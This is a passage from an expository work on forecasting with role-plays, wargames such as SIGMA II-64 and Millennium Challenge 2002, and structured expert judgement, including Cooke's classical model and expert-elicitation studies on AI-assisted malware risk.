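Most of the role-players were university students with no special knowledge of the conflicts, so their success came from the briefings and the interaction between roles, not from experts' tacit knowledge. If a game played by admirals correctly predicts a foreign government's decision, the organisers cannot credit the admirals' judgement, because students with the same briefing might have reached the same result.

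The experiments leave open whether expert players would add anything. Green disguised the conflicts, which removed most of what a specialist could have used. A specialist on the Iraqi and Syrian leaders could apply that knowledge to Deltaland and Midistan only by recognising the case, and the researchers would then have excluded the answer. The experts therefore had to rely on general knowledge about conflicts, but organisers often hope to draw out knowledge of particular people and places.

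Little evidence exists on whether the choice of players matters. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. In eight of the steelmaker groups, Green gave the chairman's role to students who saw themselves as natural leaders, and the finance director's or chief planner's role to those who were good with numbers. Five of the eight groups were right, compared with five of the nine he cast at random.

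Green recruited ten union negotiators, managers and mediators to play the nurses' dispute in two groups, the only ones with directly relevant professional experience. The student groups typically took between 45 minutes and an hour, but the professionals were still negotiating after an hour and a half, when Green stopped them. Both professional groups chose the correct outcome when asked what would have happened next, so they scored the same as the 16 student groups that were also right. They may have held out longer because they saw difficulties that the students missed, or because they knew from experience that conceding early leads to a worse deal. Recording the sessions and interviewing the players afterwards could have shown which, but Green was measuring accuracy and reports only the decisions.

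Insiders did contribute to the briefing for the nurses' dispute. Green interviewed representatives of both sides, and members of the nurses' negotiating team tried out the material after they had reached their agreement. Organisers who mainly want a forecast could similarly have experts write and correct the briefing and students play it many times.

Green's cost estimates make it attractive to use students as players. He assumes 40 hours of expert time to write a briefing, six players per group and one hour per game. If a student's hour costs a sixth of an expert's, ten games cost the equivalent of ten expert hours, bringing the total to 50. With experts in every role, the total would be 100. Pooling predictions from several groups raised Green's accuracy from 62 per cent to seven conflicts out of eight, a benefit that is lost if the budget covers only one game.

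Organisers who want to learn what experts know still need experts to play, but they should keep the experts' forecasts separate from the result of the game. If the experts write down their predictions before play starts, the organisers can compare the real decision with those predictions, the result of the experts' game, and the results of games played by students with the same briefing. If the expert games match the real decisions more often than the student games over many conflicts, the experts are improving the forecasts. Ten games of each kind on a single conflict would not be enough, because a result of eight correct to six could easily be chance.

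## Two American wargames whose results were set aside

Green could score his role-plays because he ran many groups and already knew how each dispute had ended. A government usually plays a game about a decision it hasn't made yet, and officials who dislike the result can dispute it or set it aside. In 1964 senior American officials disputed a game about bombing North Vietnam. In 2002 the organisers of a far larger game overruled the result of its opening battle and carried on.

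### SIGMA II-64 and the bombing of North Vietnam

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran a series of wargames about Vietnam, code-named SIGMA. SIGMA II-64 took place in September 1964, about six months before the United States began sustained bombing of the North. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) names national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, Air Force head General Curtis LeMay, and Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman General Earle Wheeler among the players in the series.

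Teams in these games played governments. Each team read a scenario and sent its decisions in messages, and a control group then projected the situation forward to begin the next move. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists the adjudication in the April 1964 game as free, so the controllers decided what happened, as umpires did in the free Kriegsspiel.

The best account of the play comes from Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led a wider study of American options that included a game. Kempster (1985) summarised it for the *Los Angeles Times* in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. The study tested the theory that North Vietnam would stop fighting rather than lose its industry to American bombs. Wheeler led the team that played Hanoi. When the American team bombed the North, his team sent more troops into the South. The Americans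 kept bombing, and by the end of the game South Vietnam was worse off than ever.

Kempster does not give the game's code name. He dates it to late summer, which fits SIGMA II-64, but he calls Wheeler the Army's chief of staff, a post Wheeler had left in July. Some of the details may therefore come from the April game.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the undersecretary of state, recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. Ball asked the secretary of state why they were considering air attacks after a game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". According to Schneider and Ganz, the critics were louder. LeMay, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, attacked the games as useless and biased. One complaint was that the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they put human emotion ahead of rational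 calculations of damage.

Robert Johnson thought President Johnson had probably seen the results, but Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they got past McNamara. Even if the president did see them, he might still have gone ahead with the bombing. Robert Johnson's committee could not suggest another strategy that would prevent a Communist victory, and policymakers would not accept a negotiated settlement that would probably lead to one. If the only alternative offered was to lose sooner, an official could believe the game's forecast and still choose to bomb.

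### Did the game predict the war?

Bombing did not make Hanoi give in. North Vietnam sent more troops south, and Saigon fell in 1975. The game was right on those two points, and the theory behind the bombing was wrong. But a forecaster choosing at random among Hanoi giving in, carrying on as before and sending more troops would have had a one in three chance of being right. The game gave no probability, and the published accounts of it contain no forecast of how long the war would last or how many people would die.

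The Hoover Institution, which holds the records, makes the much stronger claim that the games accurately predicted the dates on which America would start bombing and land Marines at Da Nang, both in March 1965. If a date came from the organisers' scenario, it shows that they knew the plans under discussion. If it came from a move by the American team, a match is much less surprising than a correct forecast of what Hanoi would do, because the players included people who would soon help to make the real decision.

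Anyone who counts matching dates as successes should also count scenarios that did not come true. In SIGMA I-66's opening scenario, famine had weakened North Vietnam, which had agreed to wind down the war. No such agreement followed in reality. The organisers were exploring a possibility, which is a good use of a game, but they were doing the same in the scenarios that happened to match.

Other SIGMA games had findings similar to the 1964 result. In 1962 the team playing the Communist side said that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", whereas the Americans seemed only to want not to lose. The lesson from that game was that American troops, once sent, would be there for some time. Schneider and Ganz stress that the findings stayed consistent while the players, scenarios and rules changed. This is better evidence than a single game, though the games were less independent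 than they look. One agency organised much of the series, and *SIGMA I-62 Final Report* also lists free adjudication, for a game with about four players on each side. If the controllers doubted bombing from the start, as Robert Johnson's committee did, their rulings could have produced the same result each time.

Schneider and Ganz quote the game director's 1964 comment that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment from air and commando raids. The comment refers to what South Vietnam could deliver at the time, not the far more powerful American air force, so it only weakly supports the wider conclusion.

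LeMay's complaint about air power was therefore reasonable, but it applies to only part of the result. The controllers decided how much damage the bombs did and how badly the South was faring, but Wheeler's team decided to fight on. The controllers could have doubled the damage and asked the team to decide again. If Wheeler had still refused to give in, the finding would not have depended on the disputed damage ruling, and LeMay would have had to argue that America's most senior officer had misjudged what a determined enemy would bear.

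### Millennium Challenge 2002: the opening attack

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the armed services to fight together, ran Millennium Challenge 2002 to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and coordination would let American forces win quickly. The exercise lasted from 24 July to 15 August, cost about $250 million and involved 13,500 people. It combined live troops at nine sites with 42 linked computer models. In the scenario, set in the Persian Gulf in 2007, a rogue commander controlled the south of a country resembling Iran or Iraq. The American side was called Blue and the commander's side was called Red.

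Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue commander. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said he had chosen Van Riper partly because he was controversial. War on the Rocks recounts that on the eve of the exercise, Kernan called it free play and said the opposing force could win.

Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, explains that he attacked first because Blue had moved its fleet into the Gulf, issued demands with a deadline of 27 July, and ignored two attempts to open talks. To give Blue little to intercept, he sent sensitive orders by courier and used flashing lights instead of radio to clear aircraft for take-off. The day before the deadline, he rehearsed over land with about two thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue did not react. Then he struck with aircraft and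 missiles, some launched from commercial ships. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, puts Blue's losses at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

The controllers reduced the losses from the attack to four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says they worked backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue the exercise.

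Kernan gave his side at a Pentagon briefing in September 2002, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*. The live ships had to stay in approved training lanes near the shore, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet to match, although the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The models of the ships' defences had also started shooting at civilian traffic, so the organisers turned some of them off. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, attributes the whole disaster to these two faults.

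The faults make 19 an unreliable estimate of what a real attack would have done. Four is no better, because the controllers chose it to suit the timetable. Van Riper mentions a third fault in his report, which had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer who was assessing the damage for him removed every hit by those missiles, and the total fell by only one ship. Nobody seems to have corrected the total for the fleet's position or its missing defences, though a total corrected in that way would have been more useful than either figure.

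The faults also do not explain why Blue's staff failed to see the attack coming. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, told reporters that a new intelligence process called operational net assessment should have warned them, and that it "obviously" failed. But Blue's commander had sensed that an attack was likely. Cash thought this came from experience and from talking almost constantly with other commanders, whose judgement differed from the staff's recommendations.

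This may be the most interesting thing the exercise revealed about expert judgement, but Cash's account leaves its value uncertain. Cash already knew Red's plan when he watched the commander, and he spoke to reporters weeks after the attack. The commander's hunch also did not save the fleet. A forecast written down before the attack would have shown how strong the hunch was. Cash recognised part of the problem, saying that "gut feel doesn't work real well for an experimenter".

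### What the controllers changed afterwards

Restoring the ships was the best-known intervention, but there were many others. The table gives some of those that Van Riper recorded.

| When | What the controllers did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before play | Let Blue's forces deploy for 17 days without interference | Blue could not change its orders during that time |
| 29 July | Took over the direction of Red's forces | Blue had not created the conditions for its landings |
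| 29 July | Stopped Red from using chemical weapons | This did not fit the personality they had invented for the Red commander |
| 1 August | Refused chemical weapons again | Blue's response would have been too secret for the exercise |
| 5 August | Made Red's troops on two of four islands surrender | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |
| 5 to 9 August | Scripted the Red commander's location until a planned raid killed him | Blue's sensors could not find him |

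The most important intervention was the takeover on 29 July, when the exercise director began sending orders through Van Riper's chief of staff. One order required Red's air defence units to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes, and allowed the controllers to switch the units off if the strikes failed. Van Riper stepped down as commander but stayed on as an adviser. He concluded that the result was "preordained" from at least 31 July and that the exercise could count only as training.

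Kernan denied that he had fixed the outcome. He argued that Van Riper was treating an experiment as an exercise and did not know all the practical limits. For example, the transport aircraft for the landings were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area, a real force would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the force in the experiment could do neither. This reason is more convincing than the one the controllers gave on 29 July, because it does not depend on the claim that a real enemy would have held back.

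Micah Zenko, who has written a history of the exercise, told Jones that the command's job was to run the whole event and that it was justified in refloating the fleet if the event required it. Thousands of troops were waiting to train, and stopping on the fourth day would have wasted their time. But the organisers could have restarted the game without changing the result of the first battle. They could have recorded a defeat, studied it, and announced that everything afterwards was a separate run with different rules.

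The scripted part of the exercise still showed that the communications equipment worked, because Blue's commander planned the landings from an aircraft while in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders. The controllers had cleared the way for the landings, so this part could not show that they would have succeeded.

U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise a major milestone and the most realistic assessment of its concepts to date. According to Jones, it rates the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful", which is hard to defend. But the command did not call everything a success. Kernan said in September that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that one of the others "ain't ready yet".

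Van Riper was also more careful than many people who retell his story, and rated how much each restriction would affect the assessment. He called the chemical weapons ban significant, but thought that three confusing changes to the night-fighting rules, one of which let only Blue start combat, would have minimal impact.

### Sponsors who want an answer

Cash's directorate had developed the concepts and designed the experiment, and his command then judged the results. He insisted that he worked hard to make concepts fail, and he may have been sincere. The secretary of defence and a Pentagon council that reviews military requirements could still reject a concept, but the recommendations they received came from the command that had developed it.

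In his talk *Your boss, players and sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2012), a professor at the US Naval War College, explains why such arrangements are risky. He borrows three warning signs from a study of scientific fraud: people think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects the experiment to be exactly repeatable. All three can be present in an important wargame without anyone meaning to cheat.

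Downes-Martin's main safeguard is an hour-long interview with the sponsor before any design work. The game director asks what the sponsor wants and why, why the sponsor does not already have it, and when the sponsor will leave the post. The director then writes up the answers in one to three pages, which the sponsor corrects or signs. Downes-Martin once insisted on meeting a sponsor whose staff had already explained the sponsor's top priority, and the sponsor flatly contradicted them. He also wants the director's organisation to have funding that the sponsor does not control.

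That anecdote shows that the interview can catch a misunderstanding, but not that a signed page restrains a sponsor who dislikes the result. Downes-Martin does not compare games with and without his safeguards. Informal promises are clearly not enough. War on the Rocks reports that Van Riper complained about how the command had described a similar exercise in 2001 and was assured that the next one would be honest free play. A stricter agreement would state in advance which results would count against the concept and who would decide.

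### Senior players and the chain of command

Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had commissioned it. The game director lacked the skill and courage to object. Downes-Martin therefore advises directors to recruit senior players early, explain the design, take their good suggestions then, and turn away anyone who will not play the game as designed. If a senior player tries to change the game anyway, the director should stop it and call in the sponsor. If the director's superiors order the change, the director must obey and record its likely effects in the final report.

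This scheme has a large gap when participants have to obey the person interfering. In 2002 the exercise director gave the orders, so the only protection left was the written record. Such a record protects readers only if they receive it with the results. Van Riper wrote a thorough one within days of the events, but it stayed secret until 2024.

The SIGMA organisers also tried keeping the most senior people out of the play. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* describes a one-week game for officers between lieutenant colonel and major general and civilians of similar standing. Their superiors watched a filmed summary and discussed it afterwards. Senior officials played again in 1966, but the *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* contains separate critiques from the senior and working levels, so junior participants could comment apart from their superiors.

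No one has published a test of either arrangement. Researchers could start by comparing the two 1966 critiques to see which objections came only from the junior group. Keeping seniors out may also make it easier for them to dismiss the game. President Johnson announced a large increase in troops on 28 July 1965, while SIGMA II-65 was still under way, so its players could not have influenced that decision however freely they spoke.

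### Referees who already believe the answer

A referee can distort a game without pressure from superiors. In 2002 the staff who scripted intelligence for Blue assumed that once Blue had destroyed parts of Red's communications network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper had planned to avoid this. The exercise's database described his methods, but the staff dropped their assumption only after detailed briefings from Red.

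One safeguard, as in those briefings, is to let each side explain its plan to the referee before a ruling. This worked here, at least in that the staff changed their minds. Another is to have two referees rule separately and keep both rulings. If they disagree, the organisers can play the next move from each ruling to see whether the difference matters. Van Riper's report similarly prints the naval officer's assessment of each ship beside the controllers' ruling, so readers can at least see how much depended on who was judging.

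### Stories that people remember as evidence

The sinking of the fleet makes a good story, and people have used it to support opposite conclusions. Early in 2026 the Israeli news site Ynetnews retold it in *How Iran defeated the US in a war*. After war with Iran broke out on 28 February, another article argued that America was now winning because it had lost the game. Wargaming Weekly's *Is this the most controversial wargamer ever?* lists that article among ten accounts of the exercise.

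The war doesn't fit either account well. In CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* (2026), James Jackson reported in June that American ships had intercepted nearly all the cruise missiles, drones and small boats that Iran sent against them. Yet Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz on 4 March, and in July Viscovich judged in *The Iran War Highlights New Realities and Changing Paradigms* that Iran still had the strategic advantage. The ships survived the kind of attack that had sunk the virtual fleet, but they had newer defences and were not caught by surprise close to shore. Van Riper's broader aim of keeping Blue out of the Gulf looks more relevant than his better-known ten-minute attack.

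Goldenberg (2026), a former American official, says in *I Wargamed Iran for Obama. This Is the Worst-Case Scenario* that 15 years of exercises consistently showed that a threatened Iranian regime would attack targets around the Gulf and close the Strait of Hormuz. A pattern across many games deserves more weight than the result of a single game. But he was writing more than two weeks into the war, when it was easy to remember the games that had turned out to be right. The reports written after each exercise would show how many ended with the strait closed.

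## Scoring and pooling experts' probabilities

If every player in those exercises on Iran had written down the probability that a threatened regime would close the Strait of Hormuz, the closure in March 2026 would have shown whose estimates were closest, but not who was well calibrated. A player who said 90 per cent may have understood the regime or may habitually give high probabilities. Telling the difference requires scoring the same player on many questions, which a wargame does not do by itself.

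The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed at Delft in the late 1980s, scores each expert on questions with known answers, then uses the scores to weight each expert's probabilities when pooling them on the questions that matter. Analysts have since used it on nuclear safety, food poisoning and melting ice sheets, and during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

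### Seed questions

Seed questions are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts do not. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study for the US Centers for Disease Control: of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested for salmonella in 2016, how many were positive?

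Each expert answers with three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who says 80, 250 and 900 thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the true number is below 80, an even chance that it is below 250, and a 95 per cent chance that it is below 900. The true number was 200, which falls between the expert's first two numbers.

*Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, summarises the advice on writing seed questions. Seed questions should draw on the same knowledge as the main questions and have the same format. An expert should be able to form a judgement about the answer but not guess it easily. Questions about future events are better than questions about the past, and at least two people who know the field should review the questions. For an exercise about a blockade, the organisers could ask how many merchant ships will pass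 through a certain strait next month, rather than ask about famous blockades in history, which would test the wrong knowledge.

### The calibration score

The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, 5 per cent of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45 per cent in each of the middle two and 5 per cent in the highest. Call these expected shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and call the shares that actually occur s. With N seed questions, the mismatch between them is

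2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where the sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least this large. In other words, it is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck. A high score is good.

Two invented experts, Anna and Ben, each answer ten seed questions. The true answers fall into Anna's four intervals 2, 3, 3 and 2 times, so her s is (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2). Each outer interval contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.277, and each inner one contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.122. The total is 0.311, and multiplying by 20 gives a mismatch of 6.22. A chi-square variable exceeds that about 10 per cent of the time, so Anna's score is 0.10. Ben's counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which give a mismatch of 27.25 and a score of about 0.000005.

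Anna's score of 0.10 is higher than her 90 per cent ranges alone would justify. They missed the true answer four times out of ten, and a well-calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1.3 per cent of the time. But the score also takes account of how the true answers fall around her medians, and they split evenly, with five below and five above. Hemming and colleagues warn that people often misread the score as a test of the 90 per cent ranges alone.

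Ten questions are also very few. An expert whose 90 per cent ranges miss 20 per cent of the time has a 68 per cent chance of missing no more than twice in ten questions, compared with 93 per cent for a well-calibrated expert, so the two will often look the same. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten questions can reveal only gross differences. He defends the number as a compromise because it saves the experts time and the differences within real panels are usually large.

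### Information and weights

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges every time, so the classical model also has an information score, which rewards experts for concentrating their probability in a small part of the possible range. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that covers all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, and usually adds 10 per cent at each end. If r is the share of this range that lies in each of an expert's four intervals, the information score is Σ p ln(p/r), averaged over the questions. For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, the analyst measures the range on a logarithmic scale.

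Suppose the range on a typical question runs from 0 to 100. Anna answers 20, 50 and 80, and Ben answers 40, 50 and 60. Anna's answers divide the range into the shares r = (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), which gives her an information score of 0.23. Ben's intervals are a third as wide, and his information score is 1.15. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores.

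| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each interval | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 1, 1, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.10 | 0.000005 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.023 | 0.000006 |
| Weight | 99.97% | 0.03% |

Ben's information score is five times Anna's, but her calibration score is almost 20,000 times his. Cooke designed the model this way so that narrow ranges could not make up for being wrong. Analysts also set a cut-off for the calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight. At the common cut-off of 0.05, Ben would drop out. Analysts can instead choose the cut-off that gives the combined judgement the best score on the seed questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

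The final step is to average the experts' probability distributions for each main question, using these weights. When several experts share the weight and disagree, the combined range tends to be wider than their own ranges, which can offset some of their overconfidence. Here the result is practically Anna's own judgement, so it keeps her overconfidence.

### How well experts score

Most experts do badly on this test. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from 2006 onwards, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. A well-calibrated expert would score that low only about 5 per cent of the time. Hemming and colleagues asked 58 people 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. Only 23 scored above 0.05, and age, experience and reputation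 did not predict who performed best.

These results matter for expert wargames because organisers usually choose players for their rank or record. The figures do not show that the experts lacked knowledge, since someone can know a great deal about beef inspection and still give ranges that are too narrow. The driver at the level crossing similarly had a good cue but trusted it too much.

The differences between experts are also not due to luck alone. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had answers from many real ones. If some people are consistently better than others, shuffling should spread their good answers around and lower the panel's average calibration score. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average was higher than in 95 per cent of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such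 studies. The researchers estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

### The dispute over equal weights

A simpler approach is to give every expert the same weight, which requires no seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared equal weights with performance weights in 33 studies. Performance weights gave a higher combined score in all but one, but they were tested on the same seed questions used to set them, which may overstate their advantage.

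The answers to the main questions would give the best test, but they rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. With ten seed questions, this means setting the weights on eight and testing them on the other two, for all 45 possible splits. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two approaches were equally good, the chance of so many wins would be about 0.001. In the larger collection of 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42.

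"Better" here means a higher product of calibration and information, and the whole advantage of performance weights comes from information. On the held-out questions in the larger collection, equal weights had an average calibration score of 0.54, against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights made up for this with narrower ranges. Colson and Cooke found that these weights gave about twice as much information, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide. A planner who needs a usable range may well prefer performance weights, but someone who mainly fears that the true value will fall outside the range has less reason to.

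Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the weights would do on new questions, removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the rest. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended this approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they looked across 40.

Cooke objects that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them, and gives the example of a coin. One forecaster always gives heads an 80 per cent chance, and another always gives it 20 per cent. After five heads and five tails they have equal weight, and their average forecast is 50 per cent. If one of the tails is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first forecaster by four to one. The weighted forecast for heads then rises to 68 per cent, leaving only 32 per cent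 for the removed tail. Removing a head instead leaves 32 per cent for that head. Over ten tosses, this makes the weighted forecast look about a hundred times worse than it is. The bias is real, although the example is extreme because the two forecasters' errors cancel exactly.

Cooke invented the model and helped to write the most favourable reviews, although other researchers wrote the program that Colson and Cooke used for their test. Hemming and colleagues, who had less at stake, also got favourable results in their reef study. For a typical group, the best performance weights gave about the same calibration as equal weights, but more information. They conclude that performance weights are not guaranteed to improve the result in any particular case. In one study in Colson and Cooke's collection, performance weights did worse regardless of how many questions were used to set them.

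Performance weights worked best when a panel included at least one well-calibrated expert. Organisers cannot tell whether their panel does until they have asked the seed questions, so it makes sense to ask them and calculate both the performance-weighted and equal-weighted averages. If performance weights do no better on held-out questions, equal weights are the safer choice, and organisers can still use the seed answers to judge how far to trust the panel.

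### Ranges that are too narrow when averaged

A common mistake in calculating an equal-weight average is to average the ends of the experts' ranges rather than their probabilities. If one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities keeps some probability near each expert's answer, so the combined range runs from about 0 to 11 and shows that they disagree.

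In more than half of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, averages of the experts' percentiles had calibration scores below 0.05. Such averages were also poorly calibrated in the reef study, where a typical group's combined 90 per cent ranges contained the true answer 77 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when the researchers averaged probabilities.

Asking experts for ranges helps even if the client wants only a single number. In the beef study, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the combined distributions were close to the true figure of 200. Across 570 seed questions, the average of medians was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of an equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as far as the median of a performance-weighted one.

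### Estimates before and after discussion

In the classical model, experts usually give their answers one by one. The Delphi method collects estimates in several rounds and shows the experts one another's answers between rounds. The IDEA protocol is a version of Delphi with four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and give a private estimate, discuss the group's answers, and then give a second private estimate. The organisers average these second estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and let experts share evidence, and they don't have to agree.

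IDEA also asks experts for the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and then their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. This tends to reduce overconfidence compared with asking for fixed percentiles. The organisers can convert the answers to a standard range, such as 90 per cent, so they can use IDEA with seed questions. In the original reef exercise, which used IDEA, the experts' second estimates were better than their first.

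### A pilot on AI and malware

In March 2025 the French organisation SaferAI tried IDEA on the question of how much a language model would help a criminal group develop and deploy malware in a large company's systems, once the group had tricked its way in. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's ability by the hardest puzzle it could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Each puzzle's difficulty was measured by the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

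The researchers invited 20 experts in AI and cybersecurity, and 11 accepted. Two could not attend, and two more left halfway through the two hours. The experts worked in two separate online groups. For each of five puzzles, they had seven and a half minutes to read and give an estimate with reasons, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The researchers told them that the criminals' chance of success without a language model was 25 per cent, a figure from an earlier study with professional forecasters.

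The published estimates come from seven people for the two easiest puzzles and five for the other three. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates in each group as percentages.

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A, before discussion | Group A, after | Group B, before discussion | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 27–35 | 28–29 | 25–75 | 25.5–30 |
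| 42 minutes | 35–55 | 35–45 | 25–30 | 27–28 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 30–50 | 32–45 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 40–60 | 55–60 | 32–35 | 33 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 65–75 | 70–75 | 37–38 | 38 |

Discussion never increased the spread within a group, and usually reduced it. The groups did not talk to each other, so discussion did little to bring their estimates closer together. On the four-hour puzzle, the gap between their averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. For the hardest puzzle, an organiser who ran only Group A would have reported that experts agree on a chance of 70 to 75 per cent, compared with 38 per cent from Group B alone.

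The experts' reasons explain the gap. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. One member of Group B wrote after the discussion that they should think less about whether a puzzle was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network. The exercise was therefore quite good at revealing the experts' assumptions, though nobody knows which group was right.

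Averaging hides this disagreement. The five final estimates for the hardest puzzle have a mean of 58 per cent, which none of the five people believed and which depends on three of them having been in Group A. Users would learn more from the two separate figures and the reasons behind them.

Some of the changes in the estimates probably came from experts correcting mistakes. The estimate of 75 per cent for the easiest puzzle fell to 30 after discussion, and the researchers later excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. The experts also wanted to know how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. A wargame would have to settle most of these points before anyone could make a move. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates with each puzzle because the puzzles came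 in order of difficulty. Mixing up the order would be an easy way to reduce this pressure.

### A larger model of cyber risk

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues extended the approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks and asked human experts about one of them, a model of a ransomware attack on a small business. That model had separate terms for the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. The team approached 43 experts, nine of whom took part, and also experimented with estimates from language models.

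The experts made their first estimates in their own time, discussed them in an online workshop run by people with strong forecasting records, and then revised them. With about ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, an expert could have to give 50 sets of four numbers in each round. The work took weeks or months, which may help explain why most of those approached did not take part.

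The question was clearer in the companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which specifies that a model "can solve" a puzzle if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The paper also describes a check on the experts who review the estimates. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was paying attention, but one person's ability to spot planted errors shows little about the accuracy of the other nine probabilities.

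The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, which the expert may have overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

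The researchers also looked at whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This measures how people respond to disagreement. The researchers caution that it does not measure calibration, because the whole group could be wrong.

Neither study weighted its experts by their performance on seed questions, so the experts' calibration is unknown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already solve 55 per cent of the Cybench puzzles by the time of the second study, but waiting will not show whether the experts' probabilities were accurate. Criminals do not publish their failed attempts, so nobody can count how often they succeed with a model's help. The organisers could partly fill this gap with seed questions, such as how many ransomware victims will appear on criminals' websites next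 quarter, or how many Cybench puzzles the next model from a particular company will solve. Good answers would be better evidence of an expert's judgement than a job title, though they would not prove that the expert is right about malware.

### When to ask during an exercise

The same methods can be used with a wargame. IDEA is already well suited to this, with play and debrief replacing the discussion. In an exercise about Iran, for example, the organisers might want the probability that the regime will close the Strait of Hormuz within a month of a large American attack.

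Players should answer in private before play starts, so that junior people do not copy senior ones. They can answer ten or more seed questions in the same session. Their first estimate of the closure is what a questionnaire would have produced, and the organisers need it to tell whether the game added anything.

During play, the organisers can repeat the question after each inject, before anyone announces what happens next. A player might go from 30 per cent to 35 when a second aircraft carrier arrives, then to 70 on news that the attackers want to overthrow the regime. This suggests that the player thinks the regime would close the strait to survive, even if the player has never said so. The organisers should ask only for the number and leave the reasons for the debrief, because explaining their thinking during a task can change how well people do it.

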